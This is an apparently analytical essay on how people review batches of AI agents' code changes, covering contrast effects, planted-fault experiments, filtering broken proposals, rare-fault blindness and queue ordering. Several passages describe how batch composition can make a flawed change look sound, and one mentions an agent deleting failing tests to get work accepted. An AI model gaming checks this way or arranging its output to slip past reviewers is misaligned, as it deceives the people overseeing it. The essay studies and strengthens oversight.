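### When the shift varies

Making every proposal look 0.25 better has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.75. In signal detection theory, c falls from 0.25 to 0 while d′ stays at 1.5, so the reviewer is more lenient but no worse at telling sound proposals from flawed ones.

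In a real queue, the shift would vary, because some proposals follow bad work and others follow good work. Suppose half the proposals look 0.5 better and the other half look 0.5 worse, regardless of their own quality. The average shift is zero, but the reviewer now approves 18.8% of the flawed proposals and only 67.1% of the sound ones. Both kinds of mistake have become more common, and d′ has dropped to about 1.33. If the shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, then

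d′ = 1.5 / √(1 + τ²)

In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in simulations. A fixed bias left d′ unchanged, but a threshold that varied from trial to trial lowered it. They call the lower figure an underestimate because their simulated observers perceived the evidence equally well throughout. But a code reviewer whose threshold varies still makes more mistakes about what to merge.

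The result therefore depends on how the team groups its decisions. If the team calculated d′ separately for proposals that followed bad work and those that followed good work, it would get 1.5 both times and find a difference in leniency. Pooling all the decisions would make the reviewer seem worse at spotting faults.

### Planting known faults

Engineers would write a set of changes with known faults that pass every test, as the retry change does. They would also need a matching set of sound changes, because with flawed ones alone they couldn't tell whether reviewers had become lenient or confused. Each of these target changes would appear in the same place in its batch, say fifth. A computer would randomly select whether the four changes before it were obviously broken, average or excellent, and everything else would stay the same.

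The average batch is the neutral control, which many of the grading experiments lacked. Comparing the other batches with it shows whether the broken changes raised approvals or the excellent ones lowered them.

Each developer should see a given target only once, but can see different targets in different conditions. If every developer goes through all three conditions, a strict developer lowers approvals equally in each, so the comparison stays fair.

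Another arm would separate contrast from suspicion of the agent. Developers would see the same code, but with the first four changes labeled as a different agent's work, which should weaken the suspicion but leave the contrast intact. If broken changes raise approvals more in this arm, suspicion was hiding some of the contrast in the other arms. This arm needs its own neutral control with the same label, since a change of agent might itself affect decisions. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because theories differ on whether a shared source strengthens or weakens contrast.

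In a side-by-side arm, the same five changes would appear on one screen. Developers should still approve or reject each one, so the results are comparable with those from the queue. If they had to pick a single change, the experiment would also measure competition between the options.

The queue's software would have to record each approval of a planted fault and then block the merge. Developers should know beforehand that the queue will sometimes contain planted faults, but not which changes contain them. This may make them stricter, but it should do so in every condition. The software should also log the order in which each developer opened the changes, which Beck and colleagues did not do in their emissions experiment.

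### Separating the last proposal from the last decision

The comparison between conditions needs no statistical model. But a regression can also use all the other decisions in the queue, and can help explain why the effect occurs. Li and Ding describe AI reviewers with this one:

log-odds of approval = θ + β × (previous proposal approved) + γ × (first in session) + u

The log-odds are log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of approval, so they are zero when p is 50%. θ is the quality of the proposal. Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if not, and γ is included because the first proposal has nothing before it. The session effect, u, allows for the reviewer being more generous in some sessions than others. If β is −0.25, a proposal that has a 50% chance of approval when it follows a rejection has a 44% chance when it follows an approval.

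Li and Ding checked their fitted models by predicting how often approvals and rejections would follow one another in 100 new batches. The true figure fell within the predicted 95% range in 34 of 36 cases. Human reviewers may behave differently, so a team would need to run a similar check on its own data.

To measure contrast, the regression also needs the quality of the previous proposal:

log-odds of approval = θ + β × (previous proposal approved) + δ × (quality of previous proposal) + γ × (first in session) + u

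A negative δ suggests contrast. A negative β suggests something like the gambler's fallacy or an informal quota, and a positive β means reviewers tend to repeat their last answer.

An analysis that leaves out one of these two terms can miss both effects. In *Opposite effects of choice history and evidence history resolve a paradox*, Bosch, Fritsche and colleagues (2020) asked 34 people whether moving dots on a screen were more or less coordinated than a reference pattern. On average, people repeated their previous answer 50.6% of the time, which is no different from chance. But a regression with separate terms showed that people were drawn towards their previous answer and pushed away from what the previous dots had shown, and the push was stronger when those dots had been easy to judge. A broken change is also easy to judge, so after rejecting one, a developer could be drawn towards rejecting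 the next change while also seeing it as better by comparison.

In the interviews, candidates were less likely to get a yes when the previous candidate was stronger or had received a yes. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that one standard deviation more quality in the previous candidate lowered the next candidate's chance of a yes by 2.5 percentage points at the grant programme and 4.6 at the consulting firm. When they added the previous decision to the regression, these effects shrank to 1.7 and 3.7 points, and a yes for the previous candidate lowered the chance by a further 4.6 and 11.4 points.

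The team needs a good measure of quality to separate the effect of the previous proposal's quality from the effect of the previous decision. As with the asylum judges, a noisy score would make some of the contrast look like an effect of the previous decision. The scores should come from other people who see each proposal on its own. A team could also estimate θ from the decisions themselves, but then many reviewers have to see each proposal. If all of them approve it, the estimate of θ goes to infinity. Analysts usually prevent this by assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely.

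Developers reject nearly all obviously broken changes, which makes the effect of seeing a very poor change hard to separate from the effect of rejecting one. The experiment therefore needs some batches in which the earlier changes only just deserve rejection.

Even then, the split is less reliable than the overall comparison between conditions, because the experimenter can randomize the previous proposal but not the previous decision. A developer in a generous mood may approve two changes in a row without the first approval influencing the second.

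### Why ordinary logs mislead

Running the regression on existing logs instead of doing the experiment can mislead a team, because proposals rarely arrive in random order, whereas the interview candidates nearly did. Broken changes often come in clusters, which can look like assimilation. If an agent repairs a rejected change and resubmits it straight away, good proposals will tend to follow bad ones, and the resulting approvals after rejections can look like a contrast effect.

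Even when proposals appear in random order, a reviewer's standards can drift during a session. Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated people whose threshold moved slowly up and down but whose previous answers had no effect on the next. A standard analysis still showed such an effect, because a lenient spell produces several yeses close together. According to *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion* (2022), drift can also make this false effect seem to depend on how difficult the previous item was. In a review log, drift could hide the alternation that contrast produces, so not finding it wouldn't rule out contrast.

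The session effect in the regression accounts for differences between sessions, but not for drift within one. The *next* decision can't have influenced the current one, so any apparent influence it has must come from drift. A simple correction subtracts this from the apparent influence of the previous decision. Vloeberghs and colleagues point out that this gives biased results if people adjust their behaviour in certain ways after right and wrong answers. Their own method estimates the drift directly. When it combines data from several people, it needs about 500 decisions from each, which would take 50 nights for a developer who reviews ten changes a night.

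Some corrections create a false effect. Suppose an unbiased developer approves five of ten changes, in random order. After an approval, four of the other nine decisions are approvals, and after a rejection, five are. Approval is therefore 11 percentage points less likely after an approval. An analysis that compares each decision with its session's average will pick up this gap. Treating the session effects as random draws from a bell curve, as Li and Ding do, largely avoids the problem.

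Radbruch and Schiprowski also used a check that works well for logs. They shuffled the recorded order of each interviewer's candidates many times and repeated the analysis on each shuffled version. If the effect is as large in the shuffled orders as in the real one, the real order didn't cause it.

### How many judgements the experiment needs

Suppose developers approve the planted faults 30% of the time after average changes, and the team wants to detect a rise to 35% after broken ones. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real rise, the number of judgements needed in each condition is

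n = 7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

where 7.85 comes from the significance level and the chance of detection. The two conditions together need about 2,750 judgements of planted faults. With one planted fault per batch, 50 developers would each have to review 55 batches.

The number depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| Approval after average changes | Approval after broken changes | Judgements per condition |
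|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 8,400 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,370 |
| 15.9% | 22.7% (the 0.25 shift above) | 525 |
| 30% | 40% | 350 |

These figures hold only if all judgements are independent. If each developer stays in one condition and judges ten planted faults, and the correlation between one developer's judgements is 0.05, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, to about 2,000 per condition. Putting every developer through every condition avoids most of this increase. The team should also use many different faults, since 1,370 judgements of the retry change alone would not show how people judge other faults.

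The arm with a different agent requires many more judgements. To detect a five-point difference between the effect of broken changes from the same agent and the effect of those from another, the team needs about 2,750 judgements in each of four groups, or 11,000 in total. Few teams could collect that many alone, so measuring how much suspicion offsets contrast may require a study across several companies.

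### Balanced orders

A team that can't run thousands of batches may want more control over the order than shuffling provides. E. J. Williams described a way to get it in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (1949). In a Williams design, every item appears equally often in each position and follows every other item equally often. Here is one for four changes:

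| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Broken | Retry | Mediocre | Sound |
| Order 2 | Retry | Sound | Broken | Mediocre |
| Order 3 | Sound | Mediocre | Retry | Broken |
| Order 4 | Mediocre | Broken | Sound | Retry |

The retry change comes first once and follows each of the other three changes once. A team needs as many orders as there are items if the number of items is even, and twice as many if it is odd. The developer's batch of ten would need ten orders, each given to a different developer. *The Construction of a Williams Design and Randomization in Cross-Over Clinical Trials*, by Wang, Wang and Gong, provides a program that builds the orders and randomly assigns them to people.

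A balanced order can also help in tests of AI reviewers. The first study in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) followed a fixed schedule, so drift or the influence of earlier items could have explained its results. The researchers then repeated the study with the same items in a balanced order.

But the advantage over shuffling is small. Li and Ding simulated AI reviewers choosing the best of six proposals. Williams orders raised the share of correct choices by one to three percentage points for a reviewer that treated the first position very differently from the rest, and made no clear difference for other reviewers. The gain shrinks in larger batches, where the first position is a smaller part of the batch.

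These designs also balance only the immediately preceding item. Williams described others that balance every earlier item, but they exist only for certain batch sizes and need many more orders, such as 72 for a batch of nine.

### Comparing two groups of proposals

When proposals are shown in random or balanced order, it is fairly safe to rank them individually by approval rate. Comparing the average approval rates of two groups, such as two agents' proposals, can still mislead.

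Suppose every change by agent B has log-odds of 1, which means a 73% chance of approval. Half of agent A's changes have log-odds of 3 and the other half −1, so their average quality on the log-odds scale is also 1. But their chances of approval are 95% and 27%, which average 61%, so agent A seems 12 points worse than agent B. The gap arises because approval can't go above 100%, so agent A's excellent changes raise its average approval rate less than its poor ones lower it.

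Comparing average approval rates becomes more misleading with more data. Li and Ding simulated two groups of 15 proposals with equal average quality but different spreads. This comparison falsely showed a difference 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% of the time with 150. With the regression and its standard significance test, false findings stayed close to the intended 5%.

Whether the 12-point gap is a mistake depends on what the team wants to know. Raw approval rates are the right measure of how many of each agent's changes will get through, but not of whether context affects one group more than another. A shift of 0.5 in the log-odds raises a 50% chance of approval to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. A team that looked only at percentage points might conclude that contrast hardly affects its best agent, when the log-odds had shifted just as much and the approval rate was already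 too close to 100% to rise far.

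## Should obviously bad proposals be removed before a person sees the batch?

Obviously bad proposals should usually be removed first, provided that the filter rarely removes sound ones and the reviewer still learns how many it removed. With the four broken changes gone from the queue, they can't make the retry change look good by comparison. But filtering could also make the developer less watchful or too strict, or hide that the agent is producing unusually poor work that night. No published experiment seems to have compared filtered and unfiltered batches of AI proposals, so the evidence on these risks comes from other tasks.

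### What a filter can catch

Ordinary software could remove most of the four broken changes, leaving the developer fewer to read. A compiler would reject the one that doesn't compile and probably the one that stops halfway through a function, and a simple rule could block any change that deletes tests.

The change that edits the wrong file is harder to catch automatically and might need an AI reviewer, which also makes mistakes. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions. If 10% of the code were defective, about 35% of the functions rejected using one prompt would actually be correct, or 59% under a different set of correctness labels. If half the code were defective, the same error rates would bring those shares down to about 6% and 14%.

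A second check can reduce the number of good proposals that an AI reviewer wrongly rejects. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rejected 46% of the correct programs in one test set. Testing the model's proposed fix before accepting a rejection cut this to 9%, while the share of faulty programs that got through rose only from 1.9% to 3.1%. But this check needs tests that cover the new behaviour, and a real project may not have them. It seems safer to let the filter remove only proposals that a mechanical check can prove are broken, and to let a person judge those the AI reviewer merely suspects.

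Several large triage systems with published results remove the cases that look safe rather than the obviously bad ones. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each change for risk, has an AI reviewer read it, and merges it without a person if it passes every check. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But the system handles changes that were already low-risk, so they should lead to fewer reverts and incidents whoever reviews them.

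Breast screening uses similar systems. Across the trials pooled in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, AI triage left the cancer detection rate almost unchanged and reduced the number of women called back for more tests by 11%. The detection rate held steady partly because each study set its threshold to keep it there. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled one version that cut the reading work by 44% and missed one cancer, and another that cut it by 37% and missed none.

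Removing broken proposals makes faults less common in what people see. Filtering out the four broken changes lowers the prevalence of flaws in the developer's batch from one half to one in six. Removing safe proposals has the opposite effect, so if the team also merged two of the five sound changes automatically, the prevalence would rise to one in four.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People who search for something rare often fail to see it when it appears, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with artificial baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when 1% of the bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

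The effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed a much larger share of these cancers than six of them did when they later read all 100 cases in one session.

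A higher miss rate can still produce fewer misses. In 1,000 bags, missing 7% of 500 targets means 35 misses, while missing 30% of 10 targets means 3. Filtering can increase false approvals only if it makes the developer less watchful and leaves most of the hard faults in the batch. A filter for obvious faults could do both, because it removes the four broken changes and leaves the retry change.

That depends on whether finding a compile error keeps a developer alert to double charges, and the evidence suggests it helps little. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from an airport security game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They apparently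 responded to how often each kind of item appeared, so finding common items did little to keep them looking for rare ones.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes, with a T on 10% of the screens. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, and pointed out the T after each answer, students found more of the rare Ts without raising more false alarms. But in a second experiment with two targets, T and O, the extra screens mostly helped students find whichever letter appeared in them more often. Code that doesn't compile is therefore a poor reminder to look for a missing safeguard. Subtle planted faults, like those in the experiment proposed earlier, should work better.

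Most other remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including slowing responses and adding a second searcher. Only bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known test cases in simulated breast screening did no better than having two people read each scan.

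People miss some targets because they answer too quickly, and *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses disappear when people can correct their answers. A short delay between approving a change and merging it would give the developer time to reverse a wrong approval, although a wrong approval in code review is less likely to be an accidental click.

### Rarer faults or harder ones

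A better filter would also catch some subtle faults, making them rarer, but those it misses may be the kind that AI reviewers find hard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models checking clinical notes are much better at noticing what is wrong than what is missing. Five types of remedy, including several votes and reworded prompts, didn't fix this. In another study, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both kinds of error in AI-drafted messages to patients.

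The retry change has this kind of fault because it lacks a payment number. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI-written legal documents, argues that an output contains no sign of what it omits, so a reader can find an omission only by redoing the work. Listing what a payment change needs before opening it might therefore help a developer who receives a filtered batch more than reading the code a second time.

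Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model that separates rarer faults from harder ones. Let q be the share of proposals with a fault and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find one. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having found a fault that is there is 1 − e^(−V/κ). If repairing a fault takes R minutes and missing it costs c minutes later, the checking time that minimises the total cost is

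V = κ ln(q / q†)  where  q† = κ / (c − R)

as long as q is above q†. Below that level, checking doesn't pay.

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%. If one proposal in six has a fault, the reviewer should check each for about 15 minutes. If a filter halves the faults to one in twelve, that falls to about 11 minutes. In both cases, about 0.85% of proposals are faulty and still get approved, because the reviewer spends less time checking when there are fewer faults. If the remaining faults take ten minutes to find instead of five, that share doubles to 1.7%.

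A filter that makes faults rarer may save time without reducing false approvals, and one that leaves only the hardest faults may increase the share that gets through. The model assumes that the reviewer knows q and chooses V to minimise the total cost, including the cost to whoever later refunds the customers, but a developer in a hurry would check less than this.

### A wider idea of what counts as a fault

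When bad cases become rare, people may also start to see faults in cases they used to accept. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), using a task much like reviewing a queue. They asked 84 students to approve or reject 240 short research proposals, one at a time. At first, a third of the proposals were ethical, a third unethical and a third ambiguous, as rated by other people. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it actually causes itching.

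This mix stayed the same for half the students. For the others, the share of unethical proposals fell in steps after the 96th proposal, from 33% to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the beginning, while the first group's standards hadn't changed. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*.

They found the same effect with simpler judgements. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the purplish ones blue, even when warned that this would happen to the blue dots. Asking people to stay consistent didn't prevent it either. Adding a $10 bonus for the five most consistent participants made the estimated effect about 30% smaller than with no instruction, but didn't remove it. A team that introduces a filter therefore can't rely on telling developers to keep the same standard.

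This shift would be useful for the retry change, and it's hard to distinguish from the main benefit of filtering. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots *more* common, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. Similarly, a developer who sees many broken changes might see fewer faults in a borderline one. Removing the broken changes should reverse this, so the developer will probably reject more borderline changes, both faulty and sound. The downside is rejecting the sound ones, such as an unusual but correct fix that now looks suspicious. The students' proposals had no correct answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the stricter decisions were worse.

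In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor question how general the effect is. In earlier experiments on body size, it appeared when people judged women but not men. They also cite a 2022 study by Levari in which the rare category became more extreme as it became less common, so that the ambiguous items kept their relative position. The effect then shrank or disappeared, as range-frequency theory predicts. A filter does the opposite by removing the most extreme proposals first, so it might shift standards more than the original experiment did.

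### Why feedback matters

The low-prevalence effect leads people to report fewer faults, while concept change leads them to report more. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains the difference. In one experiment, 51 people judged whether dots were blue while the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. They called fewer dots blue when they learned after each answer whether they were right, and more when they didn't. Sensitivity (d′) barely changed in either case, so only their willingness to call a dot blue had changed.

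Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice only that they keep saying no, and say yes more often to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about saying yes. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) extended the result to searching for a letter on a screen. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. The 98 who got no feedback did not miss more, but they raised more false alarms.

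Developers rarely get prompt feedback on an approval, so a filter should make them stricter. But when they reject a sound change, a colleague who was waiting for it may complain the same day. A reviewer who hears only about mistaken rejections could learn to reject less, which would bring back the low-prevalence effect. This might also explain why radiologists miss rare cancers, since they may hear about needless recalls long before they hear about missed cancers.

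### Reporting what the filter removed

If a filter silently removes the four broken changes, the developer sees only the six that look fine and may conclude that the agent is working well that night. In the earlier calculation, four bad changes lowered the chance that a fine-looking one was sound from 92% to 83%. The chance is still 83% after filtering, but the developer can no longer see the evidence for it.

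Lijo tested how a wrong belief of this kind affects an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When the reviewer's instructions gave an error rate a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. People may react less sharply. The problem also affects teams that hide nothing but quote an agent's error rate after filtering as if it were the unfiltered rate.

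Developers don't automatically trust whatever passes a check. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes than human-written ones, even when both had passed the automated tests. For changes meant to improve performance, 12% were willing to accept AI-written ones, compared with 23% for human-written ones. But the changes were hypothetical, and general caution about AI doesn't help a developer detect that one night's run is worse than the previous night's.

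A short summary could replace most of the lost evidence: "The agent submitted ten changes. Automatic checks removed four, including one that deleted failing tests." The reasons matter as well as the count, since deleted tests, for example, suggest that the agent was trying to get work accepted without solving the problem. A summary should also produce less contrast than the broken code would, because the developer has no terrible example to compare with the retry change, though nobody seems to have tested this. But it may not make the developer suspicious enough, since Biswas and colleagues found that people react too weakly to an AI's errors.

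The team could also let the review system act on the agent's record, so that less depends on the developer's reaction. At Meta, each set of instructions for the code-changing agent has its own 60-day history. Changes made under a set can skip human review only if its earlier changes have caused no production incidents, developers have seldom reverted or rejected them, and enough have been merged to judge. A similar rule could send the rest of a bad night's payment changes to a second reviewer. The filter's removals have to count towards the record, or the agent will look more reliable every time the filter improves.

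Whoever composes a batch can influence which proposals people approve, so the system under review shouldn't choose which of its proposals appear together. The team should control the filter's rules and keep everything it removes, so that a person can check a random sample. If they check 100 removed proposals and find that all deserved removal, they can be 95% confident that the filter is wrong about fewer than 3% of the proposals it removes. Getting that limit below 1% would take about 300 checks without finding a mistake.

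## How should the remaining proposals be ordered and shown?

Reviewers should probably see the riskiest proposals first, ranked by how much harm a mistake could do, not by how good they look. They should also judge each proposal on its own, unless several are alternatives for the same job. No published experiment seems to have compared different orders for a queue of AI proposals, so this advice relies on studies of search results, human-written code, interviews and mammograms.

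### Random or most promising first

A random order keeps any one agent or type of change from benefiting from contrast every time, but some proposals will still look better because they follow terrible ones. The main alternative is to put the most promising proposals first, so that the broken ones come last and can't affect how reviewers judge the others.

Sakai and colleagues compared these two orders for documents from web searches. They hired 24 students to judge 32,375 pairs of a search topic and a document, with about 200 documents per topic. Each pair got eight judgements, four from students who saw the topic's documents in random order and four from students who first saw the documents that many search systems had ranked highly. The students didn't know that the researchers were comparing two orders.

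Students worked at about the same speed in both orders, taking 13 to 16 seconds per document in random order and 14 to 15 in prioritised order. Agreement between students was also about the same, at 0.43 and 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A 2018 study by Damessie and others had found better agreement in prioritised order, but it used only 240 pairs. The clearest benefit of prioritised order was that students usually found the first highly relevant document sooner, after two or three minutes instead of four to eight.

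However, the order affected which documents the students called relevant. Those who saw the popular documents first tended to favour them. Both groups judged the same documents, so the documents' quality can't explain the difference. When the researchers used the labels to rank search systems, the rankings agreed less if the labels came from students who had seen different orders than if they came from students who had seen the same order. These results come from a corrected version of the study, because a bug had affected the original article.

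A team that sorts its queue by an AI reviewer's score could have the same problem. The retry change is tidy and passes every test, so it might get a high score and appear near the top, where the developer could trust it more than it deserves.

### Later files get less attention

Code review tools such as GitHub usually list changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 projects and found that files further down the list got fewer comments, even after accounting for the size of each file's changes, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The correlation was weak (−0.20). *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found an even weaker one (−0.12) in code reviews for the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA.

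Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a code change with five short files, with one bug in the first file and a different bug in the last. For about half the participants, the two files swapped places.

| Bug | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that left out some customers | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
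| A missing instruction that let the program run on into the wrong case | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the second bug could be due to chance. On average, participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most participants believed that a bug's position hadn't affected whether they found it. The discount bug is more worrying for the retry change, because in both cases the code looks finished but leaves out a case it should handle.

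*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for signs of such misses in the history of 182 projects. Among 756,814 files that developers changed again in a later pull request, the later change was a bug fix for 56.7% of the files that had been listed first and 61.5% of those that had been listed thirtieth.

This adds little to the evidence from the experiment. The correlation was only 0.02, and the researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" in developers' notes, without checking whether the earlier reviewer could have seen the bug. Also, only long lists have a thirtieth file, and bug rates varied with the length of the list.

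Loss of attention and contrast effects need different remedies. A developer's attention may fall as they read more proposals, even if all of them are good. Contrast depends on the quality of the recent proposals, and in the grant interviews it was strongest near the start of the sequence. A shorter queue should therefore help with attention, but it won't reduce contrast if a broken change still comes just before the retry change. Moving the broken change would reduce contrast, but the retry change might still be last in a long queue.

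Attention doesn't always fall over a batch. According to NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, readers got better over a batch of about 40 mammograms, recalling fewer women for further tests without finding fewer cancers. These readers are specialists who each read at least 5,000 cases a year, so their results don't show how many code changes a developer can review before getting careless.

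### Riskiest first or grouped by type

Putting the riskiest proposals first lets the reviewer see them while fresh. Rahman and colleagues suggest this order for files but haven't tested it. The nearest test is by Bagirov and colleagues, who re-sorted old IntelliJ reviews so that the files with the most changed lines came first. Files that had drawn comments then appeared slightly higher than in the alphabetical order. But the reviewers had worked through the alphabetical list, so this doesn't show whether they would have found more bugs in the new order.

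The order depends heavily on what "risky" means. Sorting by how likely a proposal is to be faulty puts the four broken changes first and the retry change right after them, which is the worst place for it. Sorting by the harm a fault could do puts changes that move money first, whether they look good or bad.

In an earlier survey of 1,355 developers by Rahman and colleagues, 66% wanted tools to group related files or let them choose the order, and only 10% thought alphabetical order was best. Grouping proposals by type saves the developer from switching between parts of the codebase, and can make conflicts between changes easier to notice. But it puts similar proposals next to each other, and in the grant interviews the previous candidate had more influence when the two candidates were alike.

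Radbruch and Schiprowski simulated the opposite of grouping. A program took each interviewer's twelve candidates, started with a random one, and kept choosing a next candidate who was unlike the one before. Interviewers are less likely to say yes right after a yes, and in the simulation the new order reduced this drop by about 40%, or by about 20% when the program used only the candidates' gender. Both figures are calculated from effects the researchers had already estimated, and no interviewer has worked in the new order. Ordering code proposals this way would make reviewers jump between unrelated files more often.

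### Warnings, extra opinions and flags

Telling reviewers about contrast probably isn't enough. From January to March 2023, the study-grant programme's organisers briefed interviewers on it, summarising Radbruch and Schiprowski's findings and suggesting some ways to counteract the effect. The briefing made no detectable difference. The data rule out a reduction of half or more in the contrast effect, but not a smaller one, and a warning takes almost no effort.

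Adding independent assessors helps because each sees a candidate after different people, so their errors partly cancel out, but the improvement is slow. In Radbruch and Schiprowski's simulations, both organisations would have needed about ten interviews per candidate, instead of three, to halve the effect of these errors on final decisions. Few teams would review every code change ten times.

Radbruch and Schiprowski's last suggestion is to flag only the doubtful cases. The software would flag a decision if both the assessor had just seen an unusually strong or weak candidate and that assessor's vote settled the outcome. Someone would then discuss the case again or get another opinion. They didn't estimate how much this would help. In a code queue, the rule could flag any approval of a payment change that came straight after a badly broken change. The retry change would then get a second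 reviewer, while most of the night's changes would need no extra work.

### One at a time or side by side

A developer who sees one proposal at a time may give too much weight to whatever is easy to judge without a comparison. This is the idea behind the psychologist Christopher Hsee's *evaluability hypothesis*. In one experiment by Hsee and colleagues, people who saw only one serving of ice cream would pay more for a small portion that overflowed its cup than for a larger portion that didn't fill its cup. People who saw both would pay more for the larger portion. Without a second serving to compare, people could easily see whether the cup was full but not whether the portion was large.

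*When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman, 2012) tested whether comparison also improves hiring. In the study, 554 people played employers, who could hire a candidate shown on the screen or take a random person from the pool. Candidates had already completed one round of arithmetic or word puzzles, scoring either 10, which was the pool's average, or 9. Employers earned a dollar for each correct answer that the person they chose gave in a second round. Some employers saw one candidate, while others saw a man and a woman, one with each score.

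First-round scores predicted second-round scores, but gender didn't. Employers who saw one candidate relied more on gender stereotypes, while those who saw two relied more on the scores. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparing candidates may make people reason more carefully, or may simply give them more information to correct a stereotype.

Comparison could help with the retry change in the same way. When the developer sees that change alone, its tidiness is obvious, but nothing on the screen draws attention to the missing payment number. If the ninety-line fix is next to it, the developer may wonder why only that fix numbers every payment. A sound alternative can therefore reveal an omission, whereas a clumsier version of the retry change would only act as a decoy.

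A side-by-side display is most useful when at least one option is sound, the options take different approaches, and the visible differences matter. In the hiring experiment, the useful information was a score that anyone could compare at a glance, but a developer has to find the important difference in the code, which takes longer.

The team could have the agent show its best attempt at each approach and hide the weaker versions. After choosing one, the developer would separately judge whether it is safe to merge, and could still reject every option. The evidence for this process comes from hiring and shopping rather than code review. The process requires more reading and depends on the agent having thought of more than one approach.

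### Criteria, breaks and second readings

General **written criteria** don't remove contrast. The grant interviewers' criteria included intellectual ability, ambition and communication skills, and the previous candidate still affected their ratings. A question with a definite answer leaves less room for comparison, for example "Could this charge a customer twice if the bank's reply gets lost?" No study seems to have tested whether such questions reduce contrast. Using them takes a few minutes per change, and someone has to think of the right question beforehand.

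Taking a break or seeing another candidate in between weakened the effect in the interviews. A developer can't take a long break after every broken change, but could review a few ordinary changes first, or leave payment changes until the next morning if nobody needs them sooner. The evidence that breaks help by restoring attention is weaker. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that the researchers behind the mammogram findings thought batches of up to 60 cases were probably beneficial.

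**A second look in a different order** seems to be untested. Simply letting people change their minds achieves little, as the grant interviews showed. Sakai's students could also return to any document but corrected only about four to eight of 200 labels. A second look would probably work better if the software hid the first decision and asked for a new one. This could nearly double the reading time, so it makes most sense for approvals that could do serious harm.

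A trial in English breast screening, where two people read each woman's mammograms, tested **different orders for different reviewers**. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 37,688 batches, from about 1.2 million women, to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. They hoped that with opposite orders, each reader would be alert for the cases the other reached when tired.

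Reading in opposite orders made no difference. The readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and they disagreed with each other about equally often. The result rules out the benefit the researchers had planned for, one extra cancer found per 2,000 women. But the trial provides little evidence about contrast. Fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer, so almost every case followed a healthy one in either order.

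Even where contrast effects are common, giving each reviewer a different order may not prevent many false approvals. In the example with the AI reviewer, the approval rate for the retry change was 40% among bad proposals and 30% among good ones. Assume the two situations are equally likely. If both reviewers use the same order, the team merges the change 12.5% of the time on average. With independent orders, it does so 0.35² = 12.25% of the time. Separate orders mainly make the outcome depend less on where a change falls in the list. They take almost no extra work, however, if the team already has two reviewers.

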